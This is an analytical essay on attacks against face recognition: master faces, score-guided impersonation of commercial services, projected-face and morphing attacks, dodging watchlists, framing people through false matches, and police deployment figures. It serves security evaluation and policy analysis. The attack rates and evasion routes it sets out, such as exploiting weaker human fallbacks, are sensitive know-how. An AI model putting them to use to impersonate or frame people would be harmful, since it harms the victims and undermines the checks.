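Terhörst and colleagues think that the early results came from fitting the faces closely to one model, and they argue that the problem should shrink as recognition improves. They calculated how many people a network could keep fully apart and how many of those one face could match. The best possible master face matches 12.5% of the identities in a two-dimensional example and 7.5% in three dimensions. As the number of dimensions rises, the number of separable people grows exponentially, while by their estimate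 the number that one face can match grows only with the cube of the dimension. The share would therefore be negligible in a real embedding. But they calculated exact values only for 3 to 10 dimensions and extrapolated from there, and they assumed perfect separation. Real networks still place some people close together, which allows a master face to match several of them.

### The answer in 2026

Paik, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, also assumed that the attacker knows which commercial recognition service the site uses, which is often public. He buys ordinary access to the same service to study how it groups faces. In their test on Amazon's service, this cost about $100. The attacker has no information about the enrolled person, gets between 5 and 30 tries, and sees only whether each one succeeds.

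The table shows the share of people in LFW matched by at least one of 30 faces, for Amazon's service and for ElasticFace, an open-source model.

| FMR of one comparison | Amazon, ordinary faces | Amazon, master faces | ElasticFace, ordinary faces | ElasticFace, master faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.92% | 5.22% | 3.09% | 12.13% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.29% | 0.82% | 0.33% | 1.69% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.04% | 0.11% | 0.05% | 0.21% |

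Master faces therefore beat an ordinary impostor with the same number of tries. Paik and colleagues report an improvement of up to 9.5 times, but that figure comes from ElasticFace, with five tries at the strictest threshold. The improvement on Amazon's service was 1.75 to 6.57 times at the two stricter thresholds. The largest improvements are also based on very few matches. In one strict test, the success rate of 0.04% amounts to about four of the 10,572 people in the second dataset.

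The doubt was partly right, because much of the master faces' advantage over ordinary faces came from access to the target service. Paik and colleagues also made master faces on their own model, without using the service. With five tries on LFW, these did no better against Amazon than ordinary faces, and at an FMR of 1 in 10,000 they matched 0.039% of people, compared with 0.049% for ordinary faces. With 30 tries they did somewhat better, matching 0.47% compared with 0.29%.

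Even the improved attack is weak at a 1:1 check. With 30 tries at an FMR of 1 in 100,000, the attacker's chance against Amazon's service rises from about 1 in 2,400 with ordinary faces to about 1 in 900 with master faces. The increase matters more at a door that checks each face against a gallery. By the gallery formula given earlier, the same 30 tries would match at least one of 300 employees about 12% of the time with ordinary faces and 29% of the time with master faces. Both rates are high enough to be a good reason to block further tries after a few failures.

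All of these tests used digital images. Paik and colleagues did not present the faces to a camera or attack a working site, where an intruder would have to get each of the 30 faces past any attack detection. The faces would also be unlikely to fool a guard, because those made for Amazon's service looked like white men, although the service matched them to women and to people of other ethnic backgrounds.

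### A threshold meant for police work

Amazon recommends a confidence threshold of 99 out of 100 when police use its service, compared with a default of 80. Kim and colleagues tested whether that higher threshold stops an attacker trying to be matched to one chosen person.

In one attack, the attacker doesn't know how the service works and has no photograph of the victim, but can submit up to 100 images and see the service's confidence score for each one's match with the victim's stored face. On the LFW photograph collection, the final images matched the victim 99.9% of the time at a confidence threshold of 80 and 92.8% at 99. On two other collections, they matched 95.2% and 96.9% of the time at 99. An earlier method, rerun for comparison, succeeded 21% of the time at 80 and 0.33% at 99.

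The higher threshold would therefore have stopped the earlier attack, but it lowered the new one's success rate by only about seven percentage points. An FMR measures how often strangers match by chance, so it does not limit how often an image designed to match will do so. Many of the images hardly looked like the victims to people, yet some scored higher than a second genuine photograph of the same victim.

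The main limit on this result is that the attacker needs scores. A visitor at a door learns only whether it opens, but the system's developers and operators may see scores, as may users of any application that displays them. Hiding scores from users is therefore a simple precaution, though Kim and colleagues note that it does not protect against insiders. They also submitted their images directly to the service, without a camera or presentation attack detection in between.

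The attack's success also varied between models. At an FMR of 1 in a million, it worked between 33% and 89% of the time against three open-source models whose internals the attacker did not know. It worked only 0.13% of the time against a network trained by a method that makes its embeddings less like those of other networks. This suggests that resistance to the attack depends more on how developers train a network than on where its owner sets the threshold.

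### The Ghost Attack

*Ghost Attack* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, 2026) tests a physical attack on three parts of a recognition system: the matcher, presentation attack detection (PAD), and software that looks for morphs, which are images blended from two people's faces. The attacker overlays a projected image of another person's face on their own in front of the camera. The attacker needs a picture of that person but no knowledge of the system. The researchers recorded 100 videos, each with a different original face, and took 8,482 frames from them. The table gives their results at an FMR of 1%.

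| Model | Frames matched to the projected person | Frames matched to a third person | Videos with at least one false match |
|---|---|---|---|
| MagFace | 0% | 0.04% | 2% |
| AdaFace | 5.52% | 0% | 22% |
| buffalo_l | 7.26% | 0% | 27% |
| VGG-Face | 2.84% | 0.38% | 19% |
| ArcFace | 0% | 13.46% | 81% |

Fitzsimmons and Czajka highlight a success rate of 32.75%, for ArcFace at a false match rate of 5%. Only 6.73% of the frames matched the projected person, while 25.34% matched somebody whose face was not involved. Matches to third people are weak evidence of an attack at such a loose threshold. Even at a false match rate of 1%, a stranger compared with 100 people would match at least one of them about 63% of the time if the comparisons were independent. The study gives no results for a door that must keep false matches to 1 in 100,000 or fewer. But the percentages average over faint and strong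 projections, and an attacker who found the best setting might do better.

I think the PAD result mainly reflects how bad the three detectors are at recognising a screen, so it is less alarming than it looks. The researchers showed the original faces on a laptop screen instead of putting living attackers in front of the camera, and a good detector should reject a screen with or without a projection. The detectors accepted as genuine 90% to 95% of the frames without a projection and 80% to 96% of those with a strong one. Two of the three accepted fewer frames once the projection appeared. Fitzsimmons and Czajka believe that experiments with real people would lead to the same conclusions.

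The four morph detectors, set to wrongly flag 3% of genuine images, missed between 16% and 61% of the projected ones. But the images were of little use as morphs, because even at an FMR of 5%, no model matched more than 0.4% of the frames to both people. An attacker at a protected gate would need frames that matched the projected person and got past both kinds of detector, and the study does not report how many did.

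### Changing the stored face

An impersonator can also try to change what the system compares them with. One way is the morphing described earlier, which lets two people share a document.

If two strangers' embeddings are at right angles, a stored image whose embedding is exactly halfway between them is 45 degrees from each and has a similarity of about 0.71 to both. That is well above the thresholds of 0.52 to 0.55 that Kim and colleagues estimated for an FMR of 1 in a million, so both people can match the stored image without their own embeddings being close to each other.

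However, blending two faces in a picture may not produce an embedding halfway between theirs. For comparison with their projected images, Fitzsimmons and Czajka made 100 morphs with a freely available program. At an FMR of 5%, VGG-Face matched 29.5% of the morphs to both people, and the other four models matched at most 5%. The morphs were made automatically and had visible flaws, so the results are weak evidence about carefully retouched photos. If such a photo gets into a passport, the accomplice can use the passport at every gate until it expires or somebody notices.

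Template corruption works more slowly and needs no false document. Some systems update a person's stored template after each successful match so that it keeps up with ageing, a new beard or new glasses. If the system accepts an impostor, the update shifts the template slightly towards the impostor's face, which makes the next acceptance more likely. The real owner may still match for a long time and notice nothing. A system that never updates avoids this but will fail to recognise more people as they age. A compromise is to keep the original enrolment photo and accept an update only if the new image still matches it.

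### A tax fraud in China

Criminals have defeated face verification without master faces or morphs. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems run by the US non-profit MITRE, describes one such case in *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*. Two people in China impersonated others to get into a local government's tax system. They set up a shell company and used the system to send invoices to supposed clients. According to the catalogue, the scheme began in 2018 and brought in $77 million.

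This was an injection attack, and the system failed to establish that the person in the image was actually present. A stricter threshold would probably have made little difference, because the images showed the people whose identities the criminals had taken, and a good matcher should give such images high scores.

### False matches as evidence

An impersonator attacks an access control system to get in, but may attack a surveillance system to create a false record of where someone was. That record can frame someone by placing them near a crime scene, or give a suspect an alibi by placing them in another city.

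An intruder who is matched to an employee also creates a false record of that employee's presence. If a thief enters a laboratory as a particular technician and a sample disappears, the log will show that the technician was in the room. An employee could also have an accomplice enter under his name and later cite the log as proof that he was at work. The thief may not care whom he incriminates, but the alibi works only if the system matches the accomplice to that particular employee.

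Framing a chosen person through a police search may be easier than passing a face check at a door if the gallery is a small set of suspects, and harder if it is a national database. Many searches return a fixed number of candidates whatever their scores, so the image has no threshold to pass. To put the chosen person on a list of eight, it has to match them better than it matches the eighth most similar stranger. With the bell curve used above, that stranger would score about 0.19 in a gallery of 300 and about 0.48 in a gallery of 12 million.

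A human reviewer then looks at the result, which is an obstacle for the images from the 2026 studies because many of them look nothing like the people they match. A good mask of the victim's face, or a forged video, would be more likely to convince both the software and the reviewer. Investigators have a strong reason to examine the footage behind a suspect's alibi, but they may look less closely at a match that confirms what they already believe. The person they accuse may not have access to the footage.

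The system's error rate can also mislead a court, because it is measured on people who were not trying to match anyone. A rate of one false match per million pairs of strangers may make a match sound almost certain. Under the conditions that Kim and colleagues tested, however, someone who was trying to match succeeded more than nine times out of ten at the threshold recommended for police. The original image is therefore better evidence than the score, if the owner has kept it and can show that it came from the camera.

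## Whether impersonating someone also hides the attacker

An intruder who enters under an employee's name usually wants to keep his own name out of the log as well. If a system that matches him to the employee does not also match him to himself, then every successful impersonation would also be a dodge.

Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, accept this conclusion. They write that "by definition, impersonation is also a form of evasion", because anyone trying to look like someone else is also trying not to look like themselves. That reason concerns intent, but their summary extends the claim to successful impersonation. They use the claim to justify including impersonation attacks in their evasion test. This did not harm the test, because the software only had to tell attacks from genuine faces and never compared anyone with a gallery.

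As a claim about matching, the argument fails because its second premise is true only of some systems. The premise holds for a closed-set classifier because it reports only the most likely name, so a wearer it identifies as Milla Jovovich is not also recognised as himself. The classifier's probabilities add up to 1, so if it gives her 0.85, at most 0.15 remains for him. But a system with a gallery and a threshold compares the image with each entry separately, so the entries for both people can reach the threshold.

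The argument also concerns only the weaker condition for dodging, that the attacker avoids matching his own entry. An impersonator can never meet the stronger condition, matching no one, because he has to match somebody. An intruder who isn't in the gallery has no entry to avoid until someone searches his image against another gallery that includes him.

### When two people both match

If the stored embeddings of the attacker and the victim are 90 degrees apart on a unit sphere, as is typical of strangers, and the threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.4, a face matches any stored embedding within about 66.4 degrees. As the embedding of the attacker's face moves along the shortest path from his stored embedding to the victim's, it matches only him up to 23.6 degrees, both people from there to 66.4 degrees, and only the victim beyond that.

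| Angle from the attacker | Score against the attacker | Score against the victim | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.98 | 0.17 | Attacker |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.50 | Both |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.87 | Both |
| 80° | 0.17 | 0.98 | Victim |

An attack that stops as soon as the face matches the victim moves the embedding 23.6 degrees. At that point, the face scores 0.40 against the victim but still scores 0.92 against the attacker. The attacker has to move the embedding nearly three times as far to stop matching his own identity as well.

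Raising the threshold narrows the range in which both people match. At 0.52, the lowest threshold that Kim and colleagues estimated for a false match rate of 1 in a million, the range runs from 31.3 to 58.7 degrees. Above 0.71 it disappears, because no point is close enough to both people. Andrews, Tanay and Griffin (2019), in *Multiple-Identity Image Attacks Against Face-based Identity Verification*, found that two photographs of the same person typically lay 40 to 60 degrees apart on the three networks they studied, which corresponds to scores between 0.77 and 0.50. Few owners could use a threshold of 0.71, because it would reject many genuine users.

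The example exaggerates the problem for the attacker because it starts his face exactly at his stored embedding. Suppose instead, with the other figures unchanged, that his face today is 50 degrees from his watchlist photo, in a direction unrelated to the victim. His score against his own entry starts at 0.64 and is still 0.59 when he first matches the victim. He stops matching his own entry after moving 51.5 degrees instead of 66.4. To stop matching it as soon as he matches the victim, he would have to start with a score below about 0.44, so he would barely have matched his own photo before moving.

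An attacker can impersonate a victim more easily if they look alike, but he then has more trouble hiding his own identity. If their stored embeddings are 70 degrees apart instead of 90, the embedding of the attacker's face matches the victim's after moving only 3.6 degrees toward it, but still matches his own until it has moved 66.4 degrees.

### Images that match two people

Andrews and colleagues call a picture that matches two people a multiple-identity image. They were interested in pictures that an attacker gets into a database, like the morphed document photos described earlier, but swapping the stored image with the one it is compared to doesn't change the score.

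They first calculated how well an ideal image would do by comparing the point halfway between two people's reference photos with a different photo of each person. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, about 95% of these midpoints matched both people when the photos came from a controlled photo session, and about 40% when they came from the web. Web photos of one person vary more in pose, light and age, so the midpoint is often too far from another photo of either person to match.

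They then tested actual pictures on 10,000 pairs of people, using the controlled photographs. The table gives the range across the three networks.

| How they obtained the picture | Matched both people at 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Searched 2.8 million real photographs for the best one | 1.4% to 8.6% | 0% |
| Blended the two photographs | 37.2% to 66.4% | 3.6% to 19.7% |
| Generated a face from the midpoint | 54.2% to 76.9% | 4.4% to 10.6% |

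Andrews and colleagues estimate that the search would need about a billion photographs to succeed half the time. A real face that matches two unrelated people is therefore rare, though an artificial one is fairly easy to make. The strict threshold sharply reduced every success rate, as expected from the geometry.

These networks date from 2019 or earlier, but better training does not necessarily remove the problem. Andrews and colleagues point out that even if developers push different people apart to right angles, the midpoint still lies 45 degrees from both. Developers would have to bring photographs of the same person closer together, so that the owner could set a threshold that excludes the midpoint.

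### What a search reports

If two entries score above the threshold in a 1:N search, the result depends on how the developer and owner set up the system. It may list every match in order of score, return only the best one, or return a fixed number of candidates. It may also treat a double match as ambiguous and send the person to an officer.

If the system returns only the best match, the second premise holds again. In the sphere example, the system reports the attacker until his face has moved 45 degrees, and the victim beyond that. A face that has moved 60 degrees is therefore reported only as the victim, although it still scores 0.50 against the attacker. This rule makes impersonation harder for an employee who wants the log to show a colleague's name, because his face has to move 45 degrees instead of 23.6. It makes no difference to an outsider, because he has no entry of his own that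 could match better than the victim's.

An owner who keeps the second-best score can look for double matches afterwards, but a double match is weak evidence on its own. In the earlier example of a 1,000-person gallery, an honest employee would match a second person in about 1% of searches. At a busy entrance, that could be dozens of innocent double matches a day.

### Impersonations that did not dodge

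In *PPR*, an early version of the *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks* paper mentioned above, Zhou and Ling (2024) asked whether a successful impersonation also dodges. The published tests used seven existing impersonation methods and three recognition networks, IR152, FaceNet and MobileFace. The researchers altered photographs from two public collections, changing each pixel by no more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. They calculated the changes on one network and tested the altered photographs on all three, at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000.

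On the network used to make them, between 48.5% and 99.8% of the altered images no longer matched the attacker, depending on the method, the network and the collection. On the other two networks, the black-box case, the share was between 0% and 18.2%. The difference is probably due to how far the changes move the embedding. The attacks ran for up to 200 steps, continuing after their first success, which on a known network can move the embedding well past the range where the image matches both people. On an unfamiliar network, the same changes move it only part of the way.

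These percentages count all altered images, including those that failed to impersonate anyone. Zhou and Ling also report that most successful impersonations in the black-box setting failed to dodge, and one of their comparisons allows a rough check. Images made on MobileFace impersonated the victim on the unfamiliar networks 25.6% of the time on average. They dodged 18.2% of the time on FaceNet and 2.2% on IR152, an average of 10.2%. Even if every image that dodged had also impersonated the victim, only about 40% of the successful impersonations would have hidden the attacker.

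The researchers then revised the attack to pursue both impersonation and dodging. In the same comparison, dodging rose to 36.4% on FaceNet and 7.3% on IR152, while impersonation stayed at about 26%. The highest black-box dodging rate in their tables for any revised method is 44.9%, so even in that test most images still matched the attacker.

A real watchlist would probably be easier to dodge. The researchers' formula indicates that they compared each altered image with the photograph it was made from, whereas a watchlist holds a different and often older photograph. Its owner would also need a stricter threshold for declaring a match, which makes dodging easier. The tests were purely digital, so they don't show how often a physical disguise would both impersonate someone and hide the attacker.

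### Choosing whom to match and whom to avoid

An attacker who wants to impersonate someone and also hide has to aim for both. *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* describes a scheme for this called DodgePersonation. It uses the two sets of people introduced earlier, one to match and one to avoid. The attacker produces one or more images to maximise the number of people in the first set whom at least one image matches, and to minimise the number in the second set whom any image matches.

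Each set can contain nobody, one person or several people, which gives nine cases.

| | Avoid nobody | Avoid one person | Avoid several people |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Match nobody** | Any face will do | Dodge one's own entry | Dodge other entries too |
| **Match one person** | Ordinary impersonation | Pass as the victim and hide oneself | Pass as the victim and avoid everyone listed |
| **Match several people** | Master face | Pass as any of several people and hide oneself | Pass as any employee and avoid everyone listed |

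Ordinary impersonation doesn't require the image to avoid matching anyone, so an image that matches the target is a complete success even if it also matches the attacker. The paper's formal definition requires the image to match at least one person, which would rule out plain dodging. This is presumably a mistake, because the paper lists dodging among its cases.

In one of its examples, a company allegedly used face recognition to keep a lawyer out of its venues because her firm represented clients in a lawsuit against the company. She would want to avoid matching her own entry and those of her colleagues, who might also be on the list, but she would not need to match anybody.

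Impersonation and hiding are competing aims. In one experiment, researchers made sets of ten images meant to match 1,000 people and avoid matching 500 others. The images matched 54.7% of the first group and 30.2% of the second. When the researchers required a 3% greater distance from the people to avoid, matches fell to 3.0% of the second group and 42.3% of the first. With a 6% greater distance, the figures were 0.4% and 33.7%. Avoiding nearly all of the 500 people thus reduced matches with the first group by more than a third. The attackers knew the network, FaceNet, and submitted digital images, so the experiment does not show whether they could achieve both aims on an unfamiliar system.

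### A mask, a twin and a wanted employee

If a man already listed in a face recognition system wears a realistic mask of an invented face and matches no entry, he has dodged without impersonating anyone. Ngan and colleagues likewise used protective face masks only in their evasion test. If the man enrols under a false name while wearing the mask, Ngan and colleagues count this second enrolment as evasion. When he later wears the mask to match the new entry, he is using an identity that is not his own, so this is also impersonation.

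An identical twin is the opposite case. If a listed man's twin works at the site, the listed man's unaltered face may match his brother's entry, but it will also match his own, so he has not hidden himself. Deliberately passing as his brother is still impersonation. It also fits the international standard's definition of a presentation attack, which covers human characteristics as well as artefacts, although here there is no artefact to detect.

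Doing so would also be hard. If the twins' embeddings are 30 degrees apart, he has to move more than 66.4 degrees from his own entry while staying within 66.4 degrees of his brother's. If he moves in his brother's direction, he has to go well past his brother's face, exaggerating whatever distinguishes it from his own. The honest twin may also set off the watchlist alert every morning.

The last case is a man on a watchlist who passes as an unrelated employee at a site with both a staff gallery and a watchlist. Suppose his altered face is at 60 degrees in the sphere example, scoring 0.87 against the employee and 0.50 against his own watchlist entry. If the system searches only the staff gallery, the door opens and nobody learns that he is on the watchlist. If it combines the two galleries and acts on the best match, the employee's higher score gives the same result. If it searches each gallery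 separately and acts on both results, it gets a staff match and a watchlist alert for the same face. He has then impersonated the employee but has not dodged the watchlist, and the site's owner has to decide in advance whether the alert keeps the door shut.

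## What each threat does at a door, a border gate and a watchlist camera

At a site with a staff gallery and a watchlist, a match in the staff gallery opens the door, while a match on the watchlist should bring a guard. The face and the software may be the same in both searches, so the danger of an attack depends on what the owner has set the result to trigger. The table lists the usual consequences at five kinds of site. A shop's list of known shoplifters works like a police watchlist, with store staff in place of officers.

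| Site | Goal | Immediate result | Who suffers | Who notices | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door | Dodging | The door stays shut | The attacker | The attacker | He tries again or asks for help |
| Door | Impersonation | The door opens | The owner, and the employee whose name enters the log | Often nobody | The intruder is inside, and the log points to the employee |
| Door | Denial of service | Nobody gets in, or anybody can | Staff or the owner | Everyone at the door | Staff use cards, or a guard checks them |
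| Phone or bank login | Dodging | The login fails | Usually nobody | The user | The device asks for a passcode |
| Phone or bank login | Impersonation | The attacker gets in | The account holder and the bank | The account holder, perhaps days later | Money or data disappears, and the two dispute who logged in |
| Phone or bank login | Denial of service | Face login stops working | Customers | Customers, then the bank | A passcode or a call centre takes over |
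| Border gate | Dodging | The gate stays shut, or a face search raises no alert | The attacker, or the public if he is wanted | An officer sees a closed gate, but nobody sees a missing alert | An officer checks him, or he enters |
| Border gate | Impersonation | The gate opens for someone else's passport | The state and the passport's owner | Often nobody | He enters under another name |
| Border gate | Denial of service | The gates close | Travellers | Everyone in the hall | Officers check passports by hand |
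| Watchlist camera | Dodging | No alert | The people whom the list protects | Nobody | The listed person walks on |
| Watchlist camera | Impersonation | An alert under the wrong name | The listed person, and anyone the guards stop by mistake | The guards | They stop somebody and check who it is |
| Watchlist camera | Denial of service | No alerts, or far too many | The people whom the list protects | The operator, unless the detections simply stop | Guards rely on their eyes, or listed people pass |
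| Weapon or intrusion detector | Dodging | No alarm | People on the site | Nobody at first | The weapon or intruder gets in |
| Weapon or intrusion detector | Impersonation | Impossible in the strict sense; the nearest equivalent is a false detection | Whoever is standing there | Guards or police | They respond, perhaps with guns |
| Weapon or intrusion detector | Denial of service | No alarms, or constant ones | People on the site | Staff, if the alarms are constant | Staff patrol, or learn to ignore the alarms |

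### Why the danger reverses between a door and a watchlist

A door opens only after a match, but people can walk past a watchlist camera unless it finds one. Preventing a match therefore helps a person get past the camera but keeps him from opening the door. In the earlier example, the listed man's altered appearance lowered his score from 0.82 to 0.41, below the watchlist's threshold of 0.60. This got him past the watchlist, but the same change would have kept him out of his own office.

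The effect of impersonation also reverses between a door and a watchlist camera. Impersonation is how an attacker gets in at a door, but at a watchlist camera it attracts the guards, whom most attackers want to avoid. It therefore mainly suits someone who wants to frame a listed person, distract the guards or wear them down. It can also harm listed people who were never near the camera. The UK National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) counts these people among those with an interest in the camera's accuracy, because a false alert may record them as having been there.

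Busch likewise associates impostors with access control and concealers with watchlists. He also points out that a 1:1 check uses two factors, while a 1:N door uses only one. At a passport gate, an impostor needs a suitable document as well as a suitable face. At an office door where the system compares each face with a staff gallery, an impostor needs only the face, and a failed attempt has no consequences for him unless somebody is watching.

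Raising the match threshold makes a door safer but a watchlist weaker, so a site that uses one camera for both needs two thresholds. For example, if the threshold is 0.60 for the staff gallery and 0.45 for the list of banned people, a stranger who scores 0.50 against an employee stays outside, and a banned man who scores 0.50 against his own entry triggers an alert. If both thresholds were 0.60, the banned man would trigger no alert, and if both were 0.45, the stranger would get in.

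The reversal can also occur within a single bank. At login, the bank checks that the user's face matches the account holder's, so an attacker has to impersonate the account holder. When someone opens an account, the bank may compare the applicant's face with those of its existing customers to find people who use several names. This search works like a watchlist, so a fraudster who already has an account needs to dodge it.

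The coerced phone owner mentioned earlier is a small exception to the rule that dodging is harmless at a login. She is the victim, and she dodges because she doesn't want the phone to recognise her.

### Two checks at a border gate

An automated border gate typically works as follows, although the order varies and not every country carries out the fifth step:

1. A reader takes the name and photograph from the passport's chip and checks the digital signature, which shows whether anyone has changed the data since the authorities issued the passport.
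2. The system looks up the name and passport number in lists of wanted people and of lost or stolen documents.
3. A camera captures the traveller's face, and software checks the quality of the image and looks for signs of an attack.
4. The system compares the face with the photograph from the chip.
5. It searches the face against a gallery of wanted people.
6. The gate opens if every check has gone well. Otherwise an officer takes over.

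The traveller needs a match in step 4 and must avoid one in step 5.

A wanted man who uses his own passport gains nothing by disguising his face, because the system finds his name in step 2. If the disguise also makes him fail step 4, the officer has two reasons to stop him.

He does better with a stranger's passport that nobody has reported stolen. The name won't be flagged, so he only has to match the photograph. If the gate skips step 5, it never compares his face with his own police photograph, so passing as the stranger also hides him, even if the two would match.

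With step 5 he also has to avoid matching his own entry, which in the sphere example meant moving his embedding 66.4 degrees instead of 23.6. The border agency can make this harder by lowering the threshold for the search of wanted people. At 0.3, he would have to move it 72.5 degrees. This would cause more false alerts, but officers can probably handle them more easily at a gate than on a street, since the traveller is already standing still with a passport.

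Step 5 is most useful when the police have a picture of a suspect but no name. The suspect can travel on his own genuine passport, and the name search finds nothing. But he has to resemble his passport photograph without resembling the police picture, though both show his face. A disguise that lowers his match score against one will usually lower it against the other. He is most likely to succeed if the police picture is so old or blurred that he barely matches it even without a disguise.

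A morphed passport photograph passes step 1 because the authorities signed it. The name in step 2 belongs to whichever of the two people sharing the passport has no record, and both of them can pass step 4. A search using the live face in step 5 could still find the wanted person.

### Fail open and fail closed

If the detector finds no face, the system has nothing to compare and so finds no match. A door then fails closed, because the lock stays shut, while a watchlist camera fails open, because nobody receives an alert. The owners of these systems may not have chosen either behavior.

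Owners can choose how a system responds only to failures that the equipment detects, such as a lost connection, a frozen picture or no answer within two seconds. A door controller can then keep the lock shut or release it, and a watchlist system can tell the operator that a camera is down. If an attack only empties the list of detections, neither system registers a fault.

A watchlist system can fail closed, stopping people when it has no answer, if it controls a barrier. A stadium could use turnstiles that move only after the camera has captured a usable face and the search has finished. Someone whose face the detector misses would then have to wait for a steward instead of walking through unseen. This would not stop a supporter on the watchlist whose face the system finds but fails to match, and a broken camera would hold up the queue. An open street has no turnstile, and the police can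 hardly stop every passer-by whenever the software has no answer.

A late answer can also amount to failing open. If a street camera's alert arrives after the man on the watchlist has gone, he gets past even though the system logged a match. At a door, the same delay only keeps an employee waiting.

Fire rules generally require that people can leave a building without a key, a card or a working computer. Owners often fit an inside handle that releases the lock mechanically, or a lock that opens when the power fails or the fire alarm sounds. The trade calls a lock that opens without power "fail safe" and one that stays locked "fail secure". "Safe" refers to the people inside, since a lock that opens in a power cut can also let a burglar in.

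A door with a mechanical handle can open from the inside while staying locked from the outside. A magnetic lock needs power to hold the door, so a power cut unlocks it in both directions, however good the face recognition is. An owner with something valuable inside can put a second lock further in, on a room or cabinet that is not part of the escape route, and send a guard to the outer door whenever the alarm sounds.

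### When staff take over

Most systems that deny access when recognition fails have a fallback, such as a passcode on a phone, a call centre at a bank, a receptionist at an office or officers at a border. An attacker may find it easier to get past the fallback than the recognition software.

If a phone checks faces at a false match rate of 1 in a million and allows five tries, a stranger has about a 1 in 200,000 chance of unlocking it with his face. If the phone then allows ten guesses at a random four-digit code, his chance of guessing it is 1 in 1,000, which is 200 times as high. A thief who has watched the owner type the code needs only one try.

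The same applies to people. Suppose that a gate wrongly accepts 1 look-alike in 1,000 and that a tired officer wrongly accepts 1 in 20. A man with a look-alike's passport would rather face the officer, and he does not need to disable the gate to do so, because failing its face comparison sends him to the desk anyway. Dodging locks an attacker out only if no other check follows, and it can be the first step in an impersonation if the next check is a weaker human one.

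A failed match at a border gate need not look suspicious. If 10,000 travellers use the gates in a day and 3% fail for innocent reasons, such as a beard, new glasses or a ten-year-old photograph, officers see 300 of these failures. An officer is more likely to be careful if the screen shows how low the match score was and whether the problem was the face, the document or the machine. But officers should not decide on the score alone, since a high score may be the result of an attack.

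A general failure puts more pressure on the staff. On 7 May 2024, a network fault disabled automated passport gates at airports across the UK for several hours. Border officers checked passengers by hand, and long queues formed. The Home Office said it had found no sign of malicious activity. An attacker who could cause such a failure would then be checked by officers under pressure from a crowded hall.

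When the face reader at an office door fails, guards are tempted to wave people through. If it breaks at nine o'clock and 300 employees arrive within half an hour, a single guard has six seconds for each. He will recognize some of them and let in many others because they carry a laptop and look annoyed. An intruder may only have to arrive during the rush. The owner can reduce the risk by keeping spare card readers, calling in more guards or making people wait, and by testing the guards with the same impostors used to test the camera.

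### What the police figures leave out

The Metropolitan Police in London use live facial recognition mostly from vans, while officers wait nearby to stop anyone the system matches. *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (Metropolitan Police, 2025) summarises the force's latest annual report, for September 2024 to September 2025. Jacques (2025), in *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*, adds that there were 203 deployments, usually at a threshold of 0.64. No 2026 edition has appeared, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*, but the force also keeps a running record, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (Metropolitan Police, 2026). The totals below are approximate sums of its rows up to 16 October, a few of which contain typing errors.

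For comparison, Sampson's *Can police facial recognition regulation bring meaningful reform to biometric surveillance?* describes two other trials, one by the British Transport Police at London railway stations and one by the police in Western Australia.

| Deployment | Faces | Alerts | Known false alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 962 |
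| Metropolitan Police, January to mid-October 2026 | About 4.6 million | About 2,900 | 17 | About 1,500 |
| British Transport Police, six months | Over 500,000 | Not given | 1 | 0 |
| Western Australia, five months | 1,380,882 | Fewer than 300 | Not given | Not given |

In the 2026 record, the system falsely flagged about 1 face in 270,000 against a watchlist that usually had 17,000 to 19,000 entries. By the gallery formula, that is roughly 1 false match in 5 billion comparisons. The record also has about 50 alerts marked as true but unconfirmed, presumably because officers did not establish who the person was. Even if all of these were false, the system would have falsely flagged about 1 face in 70,000, far below the 1% used in the stadium example.

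Such a low false alert rate does not show how many listed people the system missed. The record has columns for true and false alerts, arrests and faces seen, but not for misses, which are hard to count because nobody knows who the unrecognised people were. The low rate could come from an excellent algorithm, a very strict threshold or both.

To measure misses, testers have to put people whose identities they know into the crowd. The National Physical Laboratory tested Corsight's Apollo 4 on video of 401 actors and police cadets who had walked past cameras during real deployments in 2022. At one threshold that police have used, the system missed listed volunteers on 11% of their passes, with a range of 7% to 16% across the places and days of filming. With 18,000 people on the watchlist, it falsely flagged about 1 passer-by in 5,700.

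Corsight's rate cannot simply be applied to the Metropolitan Police, who have used different software, but it helps show why their published number of alerts is not enough to work out how many listed people the system missed. If the system caught 89% of listed people who passed, the 2,067 alerts in the annual report that were not false would correspond to about 2,320 passes, including about 250 misses. If it caught only half, the same number of alerts would correspond to over 2,000 misses. The volunteers were also told not to look down at their phones while walking towards the camera, so people who want to avoid recognition would probably be missed more often than they were.

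A person on the watchlist may not need a disguise. Jacques writes that the force announces the date, time and place of each deployment and puts up signs. Someone who reads the announcement or sees a sign can take another street, and no statistic will include him. At two fixed sites in Croydon, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*, officers switched the cameras on only when colleagues were present to respond. At one arrest every 35 minutes, the 173 arrests amount to about 100 hours of operation in six months. The force may still consider the warnings worthwhile despite this, since they tell the public about the cameras and may keep wanted people away.

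The railway trial is the hardest to interpret. At the Metropolitan Police's alert rate for 2024 to 2025, half a million faces would have produced about 350 alerts. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports a cost of £320,000 and no arrests directly from face recognition. Perhaps few wanted people used those stations, the watchlist was short, or the system missed them. Sampson suspects that the low number of alerts in Western Australia reflects the watchlists more than the technology. Adding a few volunteers to the watchlist would have helped to separate these explanations. The lack of data extends beyond these trials. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* cites a police inspectorate report suggesting that UK forces do not collect the data needed to judge face recognition as an investigative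 tool.

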